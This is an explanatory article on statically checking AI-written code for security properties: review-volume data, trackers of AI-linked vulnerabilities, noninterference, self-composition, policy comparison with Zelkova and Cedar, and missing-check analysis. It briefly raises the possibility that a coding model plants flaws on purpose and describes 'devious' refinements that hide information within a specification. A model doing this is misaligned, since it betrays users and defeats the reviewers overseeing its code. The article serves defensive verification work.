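# Checking AI-Written Code for Security Properties at Scale

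## The problem of checking code that models write

Static analysis draws conclusions about a program from its code, without running it. Compilers do a little of this when they reject a program that tries to divide a number by a word, and specialised tools called analysers do much more. One of the main uses of static analysis is checking security properties, which are statements about a program's behaviour that must hold even when someone tries to misuse it. Two examples are "no user can open another user's documents" and "text from a visitor never becomes part of a command that the server runs".

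Static analysis has always been used alongside human review. A programmer who wants to change a code base submits a diff, a proposed change that shows which lines will be added and removed (GitHub calls it a pull request). In code review, a colleague reads the diff, comments on it, and either sends it back or approves it for the programmer to merge. Most teams also run tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, which is a weakness for security because attackers look for inputs that were missed.

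All of this assumed that writing code takes at least as long as reading it. That is no longer true with coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and submit diffs with little step-by-step direction.

### How much code, and who reads it

The most detailed record so far comes from one mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 diffs there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged diffs within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without a usage limit. The engineers reached the target in ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer submitted 21.2 diffs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The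 median diff grew from 35 changed lines to 61. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of diffs as the work of AI.

The tools account for only part of the doubling. After allowing for trends that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use contributed a factor of 1.46, and they regard the company as a near-best case. But reviewers had to handle all the added code, whatever its cause. Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many diffs to get through. The share of diffs that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from roughly 19% to 84%.

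He and colleagues find no sudden drop in code quality, but they say they cannot rule out some loss of quality. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they call essentially flat, and the share of diffs that undo an earlier diff fell slightly. These results are mildly reassuring about broken features but are weak evidence about security, because a missing permission check breaks nothing that an honest user would notice, and people don't undo a change that seems to work.

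The AI laboratories are further along. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Lines of code are still about the right measure of how much there is to review.

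Elsewhere the share is lower. In January, Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Science* that put it at about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the United States. *Science* papers take a while to appear, so this figure is surely out of date. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers the public repositories of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, finds traces of AI in 17% of merged diffs by the end of its period. This is a minimum, since plenty of AI use leaves no trace. The same analysis finds that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of diff, including those with no sign of AI, so they seem to be reviewing all code less closely.

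The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, is an extreme case. It involved 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. At five seconds a line, without sleep, that engineer would have needed a month to read the code once.

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. For code, this means that the ability to verify it must grow as fast as the ability to produce it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue this in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, writing from OpenAI, where a model now reviews every diff. They add that nobody can assume the code-writing system is trustworthy, since it may introduce flaws on purpose as well as by accident.

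If production triples and the number of reviewers grows by half, each reviewer has twice as much code to check. An organisation can review each diff less carefully, which is largely what happened at the company above, or find a way of checking that is cheap enough to apply to every diff. Static analysis is a natural candidate because machine time is cheap, and because some analysers keep a short description of each function's behaviour, called a summary, so they don't have to reanalyse the whole program whenever a few lines change.

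### Flaws that have already surfaced

Some of the unread code has turned out to be vulnerable. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker that a security laboratory at the university runs, looks for such cases among published advisories, the notices that announce a flaw in a piece of software. (The name refers to vibe coding, in which a person describes what they want and accepts the model's code without reading it.)

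According to its own description, Vibe Security Radar starts with the commit, or recorded change, that fixed a flaw. It then uses git blame, a command that shows which commit last touched each line of a file, to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines. It searches that earlier commit for the signature of any of 40 AI tools: a line naming the tool as co-author, a bot's e-mail address, or a marker in the commit message. Finally, a language model analyzes the fix to identify the flaw and assess whether the suspect commit caused it. This last step removes commits that merely touched the same file, although the model can misclassify borderline cases.

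The latest count, for 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, is 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* reports that the site still showed this total and end date after mid-July, so the tracker has probably fallen behind. The tracker scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace only the 24%, roughly 11,000, that came with a fix. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, from April 2026, shows a steep rise, from about 18 cases in seven months of 2025 to 56 in the first three months of 2026, with 35 in March alone.

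Two of the entries concern OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can reach through chat services. In one, OpenClaw kept a list of people allowed to give it orders but checked it against display names as well as fixed account numbers. Anyone could gain access by changing their display name to an approved account number. In the other, OpenClaw built the name of a temporary file from a string supplied by the chat service. An attacker who controlled the string could include directory traversal sequences and write files outside the temporary folder. The first is a permissions flaw and the second is a data-flow flaw, and neither would have caused problems in ordinary use.

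The tracker misses AI-written code that has no AI signature. Developers can switch the signatures off or strip them out, and some tools never leave any. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, estimates in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that the true number is five to ten times higher, between 400 and 700. OpenClaw alone has more than 300 advisories, and only about 20 show clear signs of AI. The signatures are also weak evidence of AI involvement. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes on GitHub, points out that committers declare the author information in a commit themselves, so it refers only to "candidate" AI involvement. The tracker is also unreliable for ranking tools. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the cases, but Zhao attributes this partly to their leaving the clearest signatures.

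The tracker cannot show whether models write less secure code than people do. It has no matching count of human-made flaws, and the rise since January could come from more AI code, more signed commits, or worse code.

Studies that do make the comparison appear to disagree. *SWE-chat* (2026) ran Semgrep, a widely used analyser, on code bases before and after each commit and counted the new findings, which are alarms that may be false. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 findings per thousand lines, human-only commits 0.12, and commits that a person and a model wrote together 0.15. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI code with older human code from the same repositories on more than 50 measures and found only small differences. But it identified AI code by comments in which developers admit to it, such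 as "generated by ChatGPT", and a developer who writes that comment has probably looked at the code. The two results are reasonably consistent if what matters is whether a person read the code. That is a guess, though neither study contradicts it. If it is right, the decline in human review is the main concern.

### What an automatic checker can promise

An analyser can raise a false alarm, by reporting a violation that cannot occur, or miss a bug, by failing to report a violation that can. It is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it misses no violation of the property it checks. If a sound analyser reports nothing and its assumptions hold, the code has the property. A clean report from an unsound analyser does not establish this, because the analyser may have missed a violation.

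It is hard to build an analyser that misses few bugs and also raises few false alarms. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy, since an analyser that flags every program is sound and one that flags nothing raises no false alarms, but neither is useful. The problem gets harder as the volume of code grows. If an analyser raised one false alarm for every ten diffs, a developer at the company that He and colleagues studied would have had about two a month to deal with in early 2025 and more than four in April 2026. People stop reading a tool's reports when too many are false alarms, which is why Trębacz and colleagues let OpenAI's model reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms.

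Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out an analyser that makes neither error. The theorem applies to any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever deletes a file, although any text editor can check whether the program contains the word "delete".

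The reason is short enough to give. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Now imagine a perfect checker for the property "never deletes a file". Take any program P and build a new program Q that runs P with P's own deletions switched off and then, once P has stopped, deletes one file. Q deletes a file exactly when P stops. So the perfect checker, applied to Q, would reveal whether P stops, and Turing proved that nothing can do that for every P. The checker cannot exist. (Strictly, Rice's theorem is about the results that a program computes from its inputs, but the same construction works for effects such as deleting files.)

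The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but an analyser could still be right about nearly all the programs people actually write. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

Every automatic checker for such a property therefore has some limitation. Some miss violations because they look only for patterns that usually mean trouble. Others raise false alarms. A sound analyser typically treats more things as possible than really are, so if a program deletes a file only when n and n + 1 are both even, an analyser that does not track whether numbers are even will report a deletion that can never happen. A checker can also leave cases undecided, by returning "don't know" or running out of time. Or it can restrict the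 programs it accepts. For example, the Linux kernel's verifier checks small programs that users load into the kernel and rejects any that it cannot show to be safe, so the programmer has to rewrite the code until it passes. Most practical tools combine several of these limitations, and which ones are tolerable depends a good deal on the property.

### A small program and two diffs

The example throughout is a small document service. It receives a request, `req`, from a logged-in user and identifies the user from the login. The request contains a document number, `id`, and the name of a visual theme, both of which the sender can set to anything.

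```
download(req):
    doc = load(req.user, req.id)
    return render(doc, req.theme)

load(user, id):
    doc = db.get(id)
    if doc.owner != user: deny()
    return doc

render(doc, theme):
    template = read_file(template_path(theme))
    return fill(template, doc)

template_path(theme):
    name = clean(theme)      # keeps only letters and digits
    return "templates/" + name
```

`download` calls `load`, which fetches the document from the database and checks that the user owns it. If the user doesn't own it, `deny` ends the request with an error. `download` then calls `render`, which needs a template file for the theme. `template_path` cleans the theme's name and turns it into a file path, `read_file` reads the file at that path, and `fill` puts the document's text into the template.

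A coding agent now submits two diffs. Lines with a plus sign are new, and lines with a minus sign go away. Diff A adds a function that lets users export a document as a PDF, and it fetches the document from the database directly:

```
+ export(req):
+     doc = db.get(req.id)
+     return to_pdf(doc)
```

Diff B rewrites `template_path` as a single line and drops the cleaning:

```
  template_path(theme):
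-     name = clean(theme)      # keeps only letters and digits
-     return "templates/" + name
+     return "templates/" + theme
```

Both diffs pass the tests.

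## Which security properties show in a single run of a program

Suppose diff A has been merged and a user called Bob asks `export` for document 7, which belongs to Alice. The service fetches the document, turns it into a PDF and sends it to him. Now suppose diff B has been merged and Bob sends `../private/keys` as the theme. The two dots mean "the folder above", so the service reads a file of keys outside the templates folder. In both cases, a record of that one run is enough to prove that something went wrong. Other security properties can fail without any single run showing it, so they need different methods of checking.

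### Runs, safety and liveness

The usual way to sort these properties comes from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009), which models a run, or trace, as an infinite sequence of states. A state records whatever matters about the program at one moment, such as the values of its variables and the request it is handling. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. The model represents a program as the set of all the runs it can produce.

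A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a program has the property if every one of its runs is in that set. One example is access control, which Clarkson and Schneider define with a table of each user's rights over each object. A run is acceptable if, at every step, the user has the rights that the operation needs, according to the table just before that step. Checking this for one run requires no knowledge of any other run.

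Access control is also a safety property, which means that every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no acceptable run shares. Once Bob has Alice's PDF, nothing the service does afterwards can make the run acceptable. The rule that diff B breaks, "the service reads no template from outside the templates folder", is a safety property for the same reason. A monitor can enforce such rules by watching the program and stopping it just before it would break one, as Fredrikson points out in *Lecture Notes on Information Flow*, written for a course at Carnegie Mellon University.

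Guaranteed service requires that every request eventually gets a response. It is also a trace property, but no finite part of a run can violate it. Even if Bob's request has waited for a year, the response could still come. Properties like this are called liveness properties, which means that every finite beginning of a run can be continued in some way that satisfies the property. Engineers often avoid this difficulty by setting a deadline. "Every request gets a response within one second" is a safety property, because a run violates it as soon as one request has waited more than a second.

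Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In "Alice eventually gets her document when she asks for it, and nobody else ever does", the first clause is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every trace property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold.

### Policies that compare runs

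Now take the policy "the mean response time over all runs is at most one second". A run in which every response takes ten seconds may be perfectly compatible with it, provided that such runs are rare. Whether the slow run is acceptable depends on the program's other runs, so no set of acceptable runs can express the policy. (The policy "in each run, the mean response time is at most one second" is an ordinary trace property.)

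Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for a property of the whole set of a program's runs. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a program satisfies it if the program's full set of runs is one of those sets. Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty, which contains all the sets made up only of runs that satisfy the trace property.

The hyperproperties that matter most for security concern secrecy. "No user can open another user's documents" is a safety property, but "no user can learn anything about another user's documents" is not even a trace property. Suppose that a coding agent writes these four lines to answer requests for a document that the user doesn't own:

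```
if exists == 1:
    reply = "denied"
else:
    reply = "not found"
```

Here `exists` is 1 if another user has a document with the requested number, and 0 if nobody does. Bob never opens anything he shouldn't, but he can find out which documents exist by trying one number after another.

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, rules this out. It is the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what an unprivileged observer sees. To state it for a deterministic program, meaning one that always does the same thing from the same starting state, divide the variables into secret ones (`exists`) and public ones (`reply`). Write s₁ ≈ s₂ if the states s₁ and s₂ agree on every public variable, and final(s) for the state in which the program ends if it starts in s. Then noninterference, in essentially the form that Fredrikson gives, is:

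```
for all starting states s₁ and s₂:
    if s₁ ≈ s₂, then final(s₁) ≈ final(s₂)
```

The four lines fail this. Two starting states can both have an empty `reply` while `exists` is 0 in one and 1 in the other. They agree on the public part, but one run ends with "not found" and the other with "denied". The formula covers only runs that end, so a program that loops forever whenever the secret is 1 satisfies it. It also ignores how long a run takes.

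A single run can never show that a program violates noninterference. Suppose a tester sees only the run in which `exists` is 1 and the reply is "denied". A program that always replies "denied" leaks nothing and would have given the same result. The same argument works for any run, because some program that ignores the secret could have produced the same public result.

Fredrikson uses a guessing game to show that a single run may not reveal whether a program leaks a secret. One player chooses a starting value, 0 or 1, for a secret variable. The other secretly picks one of three programs, runs it on that value and shows the first player the run. One program sets a public variable to the opposite of the secret, and the other two set it to constants. If the second player picks well, the first has only an even chance of naming the right program. But if the first player can see runs from both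 starting values, they can identify the leaky program, because only its public result changes with the secret.

Two runs that start with the same public data and end with different public data show that a program violates noninterference, whatever its other runs do. This makes noninterference a 2-safety hyperproperty. In general, a hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation shows in finite parts of at most k runs, so an ordinary safety property is 1-safety. Some violations take more runs to show. If a program stores a password in five pieces, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and outputs one piece per run, it takes five runs to show that the program reveals the whole password. A limit on mean response time isn't k-safety for any k, because however many slow runs there are, enough quick ones can bring the mean back under the limit.

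A monitor that watches one run at a time cannot detect a violation of noninterference, and neither can a test that compares one result with the expected one. An analyser has a better chance because it can use the code to reason about pairs of runs.

### Checking two runs as one

The standard way to do this is self-composition, which Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk describe in *Secure information flow by self-composition* (2011). It turns a question about two runs of one program into a question about one run of a larger program. First, make two copies of the program and rename the variables so that the copies share none. Then assume that the public variables start out equal, and leave the secret ones free to differ. Run both copies, and assert at the end that the public variables are still equal. For the four lines above, the result is:

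```
assume reply1 == reply2

if exists1 == 1: reply1 = "denied"
else:            reply1 = "not found"

if exists2 == 1: reply2 = "denied"
else:            reply2 = "not found"

assert reply1 == reply2
```

Each of the two secrets can be 0 or 1, which gives four cases. The assertion holds when the secrets are equal and fails when they differ. A failing run of this larger program consists of two runs of the original and shows exactly what leaks. If the agent changes "denied" to "not found", the assertion holds in all four cases, so the program satisfies noninterference even though it still branches on the secret. Taint analysis, an approximation that tracks data from one variable to the next, needs less computation but has trouble with branches like these.

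The renaming is necessary because otherwise both copies would use the same `reply`. The second would overwrite the first one's result, and the assertion would compare a variable with itself.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works for every k-safety hyperproperty. A program satisfies such a hyperproperty exactly when k copies of it, run in parallel, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. So in principle, any tool that can check assertions can check noninterference.

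In practice, checking a pair of copies takes a lot of computation, and *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) gives two reasons. The first is size. If a program has a million possible states, a pair of copies has up to a trillion. The second is the order in which the copies run. If a loop adds up a thousand public numbers and the first copy finishes before the second starts, the checker has to work out what the loop computes to show that the totals match. If the copies alternate rounds, the checker only has to show that the totals are equal after every round. Alternating is harder to arrange when the secret affects the number of rounds, so the paper's method searches for an order that makes the proof simple, and the order can change partway through.

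### When a correct program leaks a secret

Programmers usually start from a design that leaves some choices open, then write a program that settles them. The program refines the design if every run of the program is also a run that the design allows. Refinement always preserves trace properties, because if every run the design allows is acceptable, so is every run of the program.

Hyperproperties are less robust. Adapting an example from Clarkson and Schneider, suppose that a design reads a secret bit and then outputs 0 or 1, either of which it allows whatever the secret is. One program that refines it keeps only two of the four possible runs:

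| Secret bit | Output | Allowed by the design | Kept by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Under the design, an observer who sees a 1 cannot rule out either value of the secret. The program does nothing that the design forbids, but it reveals the secret by outputting it every time.

Refinement preserves exactly the hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies the hyperproperty, so does every subset of it. Clarkson and Schneider show that all trace properties and all k-safety hyperproperties are closed in this way. That includes the noninterference formula above, because removing runs can't create a pair that disagrees.

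The example doesn't contradict this, because the loose design never satisfied that formula. From the same start, the design can output 0 on one occasion and 1 on another, which the formula forbids when extended to programs that make choices. The extended version, observational determinism, requires the program to look deterministic to an unprivileged observer. The design satisfies a weaker requirement, generalized noninterference, which says that for any two runs there must be a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. In the table, the run with secret 0 and output 0 and the run with secret 1 and output 1 together require a run with secret 0 and output 1, which the program dropped.

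Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, give a simple test for whether refinement preserves a policy, based on how the policy is written. If the policy refers only to "all" runs, refinement preserves it. If it also requires that some further run exist, refinement may remove that run, so the policy is guaranteed in general only when the new system has exactly the same runs as the old one. Refinement doesn't preserve mean response time either, because it can remove the quick runs and keep the slow ones.

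One answer is to require the strict version, observational determinism, from the start. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) notes that programs that satisfy it are immune to this kind of attack. However, it also forbids harmless variation, such as two parts of a program finishing in an unpredictable order that does not depend on any secret.

The weaker version is also much harder to check. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) builds on a method that treats the check as a game. One player constructs a run step by step, and the other has to answer with a matching run. Solving the game takes little computation, but the second player can lose even when the program is secure, because it doesn't know what the first will do next. The paper shows that suitable hints about the future always prevent these losses. Its prototype finds the hints automatically,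 but only for small systems.

### A stack that leaks

The same failure can occur in ordinary data structures. Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, give an example with a stack, a list where `push` adds an item and `pop` removes the newest one. In an atomic stack, each operation happens in one indivisible step. A stack by Afek and colleagues lets operations overlap. It keeps its items in an array, along with a counter that marks the first unused position. A `pop` reads the counter and then walks backwards from there until it finds an item. This stack refines the atomic one, so a program that uses it only gets results that the atomic stack could also have given.

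The program in the example has three threads, which are parts that run at the same time:

- Thread 1 pushes 0, then pops an item into the public variable `low1`.
- Thread 2 pushes 1, then pops an item into the public variable `low2`.
- Thread 3 waits until 0 and 1 are on the stack, pushes 2, and then reads a secret bit.

An attacker controls the scheduler and chooses which thread takes the next step. Each choice can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the secret. The attacker wants `low1` to equal the secret in every run.

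This is impossible with the atomic stack. Suppose 0 is pushed before 1 (the other case is similar). If thread 3 pushes 2 before both pops have happened, the pops return 1 and 2, so neither can match a secret of 0. If both pops happen before thread 3 pushes 2, their results are already fixed when thread 3 reads the secret.

With the other stack, the scheduler can start both pops and freeze each one just after it has read the counter. Thread 3 then pushes 2 into a position that neither pop will read, and reads the secret. The pop that resumes first gets the 1, and the other gets the 0. The scheduler resumes thread 1 first if the secret is 1 and thread 2 first if the secret is 0, so `low1` equals the secret in both cases.

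Each of these runs is also possible with the atomic stack. But the atomic stack must determine the order of the pops before thread 3 reads the secret, while the other stack can determine it afterwards.

Attiya and Enea propose a stricter refinement that closes this gap. It amounts to requiring that each step of the new version match some steps of the old one, chosen without knowledge of later steps in the run. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) shows that this matching is not quite enough when runs can go on forever, and adds a condition that the old version must keep making progress.

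### What carries over when code is rewritten

Coding agents constantly rewrite code, and each rewrite is usually checked against the old functional specification or the tests that stand in for it. These checks don't ensure secrecy. Suppose the document service's specification requires every new document to get an unused number. The old code picks numbers at random from a huge range. An agent replaces this with a counter, which is simpler and also meets the specification. Bob can now create one document on Monday and another on Friday, then compare their numbers to work out how many documents everyone else created in between. A test that looks at one run at a time won't detect this leak because every number is valid.

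Safety properties such as access control still hold after a rewrite that only narrows what the program can do. But most diffs also add behaviour. Diff A adds runs in which `export` sends out documents, and diff B adds runs in which the service reads files elsewhere on the machine. An earlier result about permissions doesn't cover these new runs. Secrecy may need checking again even when a rewrite adds no behaviour.

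A developer can also exploit this gap on purpose. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) describes "devious" refinements, which meet the specification while hiding extra behaviour. Specifications often treat several stored values as equivalent, as when any nonzero number may count as "true". A malicious developer can hide information in the choice between those values and use it later to change the program's results. This is a concern if, as Trębacz and colleagues argue, nobody can assume the system writing the code is trustworthy.

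Researchers have proposed several ways to make secrecy survive a rewrite, mostly by placing stricter requirements on the rewrite. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) uses conditions on a program's individual steps that together imply noninterference, and it accepts a new version only if the conditions that held for the old one still hold. In Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project*, a specification describes acceptable programs rather than acceptable runs, so secrecy can be one of the requirements, and narrowing the choice of programs can never lose it. The institute has tried this on simple examples. For a code base that changes every day, it is probably more realistic to write the secrecy requirement separately, in the strict form where possible, and recheck it after every rewrite that could affect it.

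## Permissions: who may do what

A running system rarely keeps its table of access rights in one place. Part of it is in policy files, part is in `if` statements scattered through the code, and some of what a user can do appears in neither.

### Permission, check and authority

A permission is an entry in a policy that lets a principal perform an action on a resource. A principal is a user, or a program that acts under its own account. The document service has its own account in the database, and the database's policy lets that account read every document because the service has to answer requests from all users. Bob has no account in the database, so he has no permissions there.

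A check is code that decides, while the program runs, whether a request may go ahead. The service's only check on documents is the line in `load` that compares `doc.owner` with `user`. This is object-level authorization, a check that a user may act on a particular record. Checking only whether Bob is logged in would be weaker, because the result would be the same for Alice's documents as for his own.

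Authority is everything a principal can bring about, including through others. Before diff A, Bob had no way to read Alice's documents. Diff A gives him authority to read every document in the database, because `export` uses the service's permission to fetch any document whose number he sends. The diff changes no policy and removes no check, so someone who reviewed only the policy files would miss this.

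Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out two relevant design principles in 1975. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions that its job requires. Complete mediation means that every access to every object passes a check. Diff A breaks complete mediation. Least privilege would have limited the damage from diff B, because Bob's `../private/keys` would have returned an error if the service's account couldn't read the folder of keys.

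Both diffs turn the service into what Norm Hardy, in 1988, called a confused deputy. His example was a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The write succeeded because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the user didn't. Nothing in the compiler's request to the operating system showed who had chosen the file. In the same way, Bob supplies a document number or a theme, and the service uses its own permissions on his behalf.

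A deputy can avoid this by checking the requester's rights before it acts, or by acting with the requester's permissions instead of its own. Many databases support the second approach through row-level security, which returns only the rows that the current user may see, but someone has to write the policies that determine which rows those are. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, cite an advisory about sites generated by Lovable, a vibe-coding platform. The sites' row policies were so weak that visitors could read arbitrary users' data without logging in.

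### Comparing two versions of a policy

Flaws in a policy are easier to find than flaws in code. Rice's theorem is about general-purpose programs, which can loop forever, but policy languages usually leave out general loops. A policy is then a function that takes a request and returns yes or no, and a tool can translate it into a logical formula. A solver searches for values that make the formula true, or proves that none exist. The solvers in this section are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which can handle text and numbers as well as true and false.

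Suppose the document service lets people share documents and keeps the rule for this in a policy file. A coding agent submits a diff that shortens the rule:

```
  permit(principal, action == Action::"Share", resource)
  when {
-     principal in resource.editors && resource.owner == principal
+     principal in resource.editors
  };
```

Write e for "the user is an editor of this document" and o for "the user owns this document". To find out whether the diff gives anyone new access, the tool asks the solver for a request that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't:

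```
old policy:    e ∧ o
new policy:    e

new ∧ ¬old  =  e ∧ ¬(e ∧ o)
            =  e ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬o)
            =  e ∧ ¬o
```

The solver answers with e true and o false, which is an editor who is not the owner. In concrete terms, Bob could now share document 7, which he edits and Alice owns. The reverse query, old ∧ ¬new, comes to e ∧ o ∧ ¬e, which no values can satisfy, so nobody has lost access. The two queries together give one of four verdicts:

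| Does new ∧ ¬old have a solution? | Does old ∧ ¬new have a solution? | Verdict on the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| yes | no | more permissive |
| no | yes | less permissive |
| yes | yes | incomparable: some requests gain access and others lose it |

Comparing the new policy with the old one covers every possible request, and nobody has to write a specification, because the old policy serves as one. The comparison can't determine whether a change is a good idea, but a busy reviewer can answer a question like "Should an editor who isn't the owner be able to share this?" in a few seconds.

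### Zelkova and Cedar

Amazon runs this kind of analysis on a very large scale. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets customers write policies for their storage, message queues and other resources, and a tool called Zelkova analyses them. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain the translation. An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny something, and a request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. The formula is therefore:

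```
(allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ ...) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ ...)
```

This also shows why reading one statement at a time isn't enough, since a denial anywhere in the list can cancel it.

One example is a folder for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read the whole folder, except that students can't read the answers. Y allows everything that X allows, but it also lets people outside the university read the answers, because "everyone" includes them. Someone could still mistake Y for a shorter way to write X.

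Zelkova can also compare a policy with a fixed limit, such as "only requests from the university's network may read these files", which is itself written as a policy. Some limits are built in. For example, AWS's storage console uses Zelkova to label folders "Public" or "Not Public".

In 2018, Backes and colleagues reported that Zelkova ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and the volume has grown since. It answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, although the problem is hard in theory. AWS policies can contain wildcards, which make the problem PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the worst cases. Some of these cases look simple. Neither of the two general solvers that Zelkova used could decide whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where a star stands for any characters, so Amazon wrote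 its own extension for such cases. If Zelkova runs out of time or encounters something it can't handle, it returns "unknown".

Cedar, used in the sharing example above, is a newer policy language, also from Amazon. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the language was designed partly to make this analysis exact, and illustrates the analysis with a to-do list application. One policy lets every user create lists and view the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. A developer tidies these up by merging them into a single policy with an exception for interns. The solver finds a request on which the two versions differ. When an intern asks to view his own lists, the old policies allow it and the new one doesn't. The exception was meant to apply only to creating lists, and adding one condition to the new policy fixes it.

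Cutler and colleagues prove that the solver finds a difference between two policies exactly when a real one exists. Groups made this hard because teams can contain other teams. Without further rules, the solver may report a difference that occurs only when team A is inside team B and B is inside A, which can never happen. Adding the rule "no team is ever inside itself" for all possible teams would prevent this but make the problem undecidable. Cedar's translation adds the rule only for the finitely many users, teams and resources that the policies refer to, and the proof shows that this is enough. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the example policies.

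According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error when it runs. If that policy was supposed to forbid something, Cedar may allow a request that the policy should have blocked. A separate validator catches most such errors in advance, so running it matters for security.

A conference talk, *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are likely unnecessary for AWS policies. Many dangerous policies are indeed easy to spot because they contain a star where a name should be, but Backes and colleagues describe one that is not. A message queue should accept messages only from one named source, but the condition in its policy has the prefix `ForAllValues`, which changes the meaning to "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source passes, so anyone can write to the queue. A search for suspicious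 patterns could easily miss this, since the condition is there and names the right source. The solver takes only a fraction of a second per diff, so simpler methods have little advantage.

A more serious limitation is that comparing policies covers permissions but not authority. Suppose Bob can't read a folder but can start a machine whose account can. Each policy may look reasonable by itself, but together they may let Bob read the folder through the machine. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* points out that preventing this kind of privilege escalation often requires analyzing how resources in different services relate.

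A policy also has no effect unless the code checks it. With Cedar, each function that handles a request should call `is_authorized` first. If an agent adds an `export` function without this call, the policy files don't change, so no comparison of policies will reveal the omission.

### Finding a path with no check

Missing permission checks are common and can do a lot of harm. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) notes that missing authorization rose from ninth to fourth place in the 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, an American non-profit. In November 2025, an access-control flaw in OpenReview, a peer-review website, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) report in *ABSENTIA* that people who obtained the data harassed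 reviewers and offered them bribes.

Static analysis can look for missing checks by determining whether every path from an entry point to a protected operation goes through a check. It needs lists of the entry points, the protected operations and the checks. For the document service, the entry points are `download` and `export`, the functions that a request can reach directly. The protected operations are `fill` and `to_pdf`, which put a document's text into a response. The only check compares `doc.owner` with the user and calls `deny` if they differ.

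The analyser starts at each entry point with the mark "unchecked" and follows the code, including the functions that it calls. When it passes a check, the mark changes to "checked" on the branch that continues. If two branches meet again, the mark stays "checked" only if it was "checked" on both. The analyser reports any protected operation that it reaches while the mark is "unchecked". With diff A merged, the result is:

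```
download                                unchecked
    load:    doc = db.get(id)           unchecked
    load:    owner matches user         checked
    render:  fill(template, doc)        checked      no report

export                                  unchecked
    doc = db.get(req.id)                unchecked
    to_pdf(doc)                         unchecked    REPORT
```

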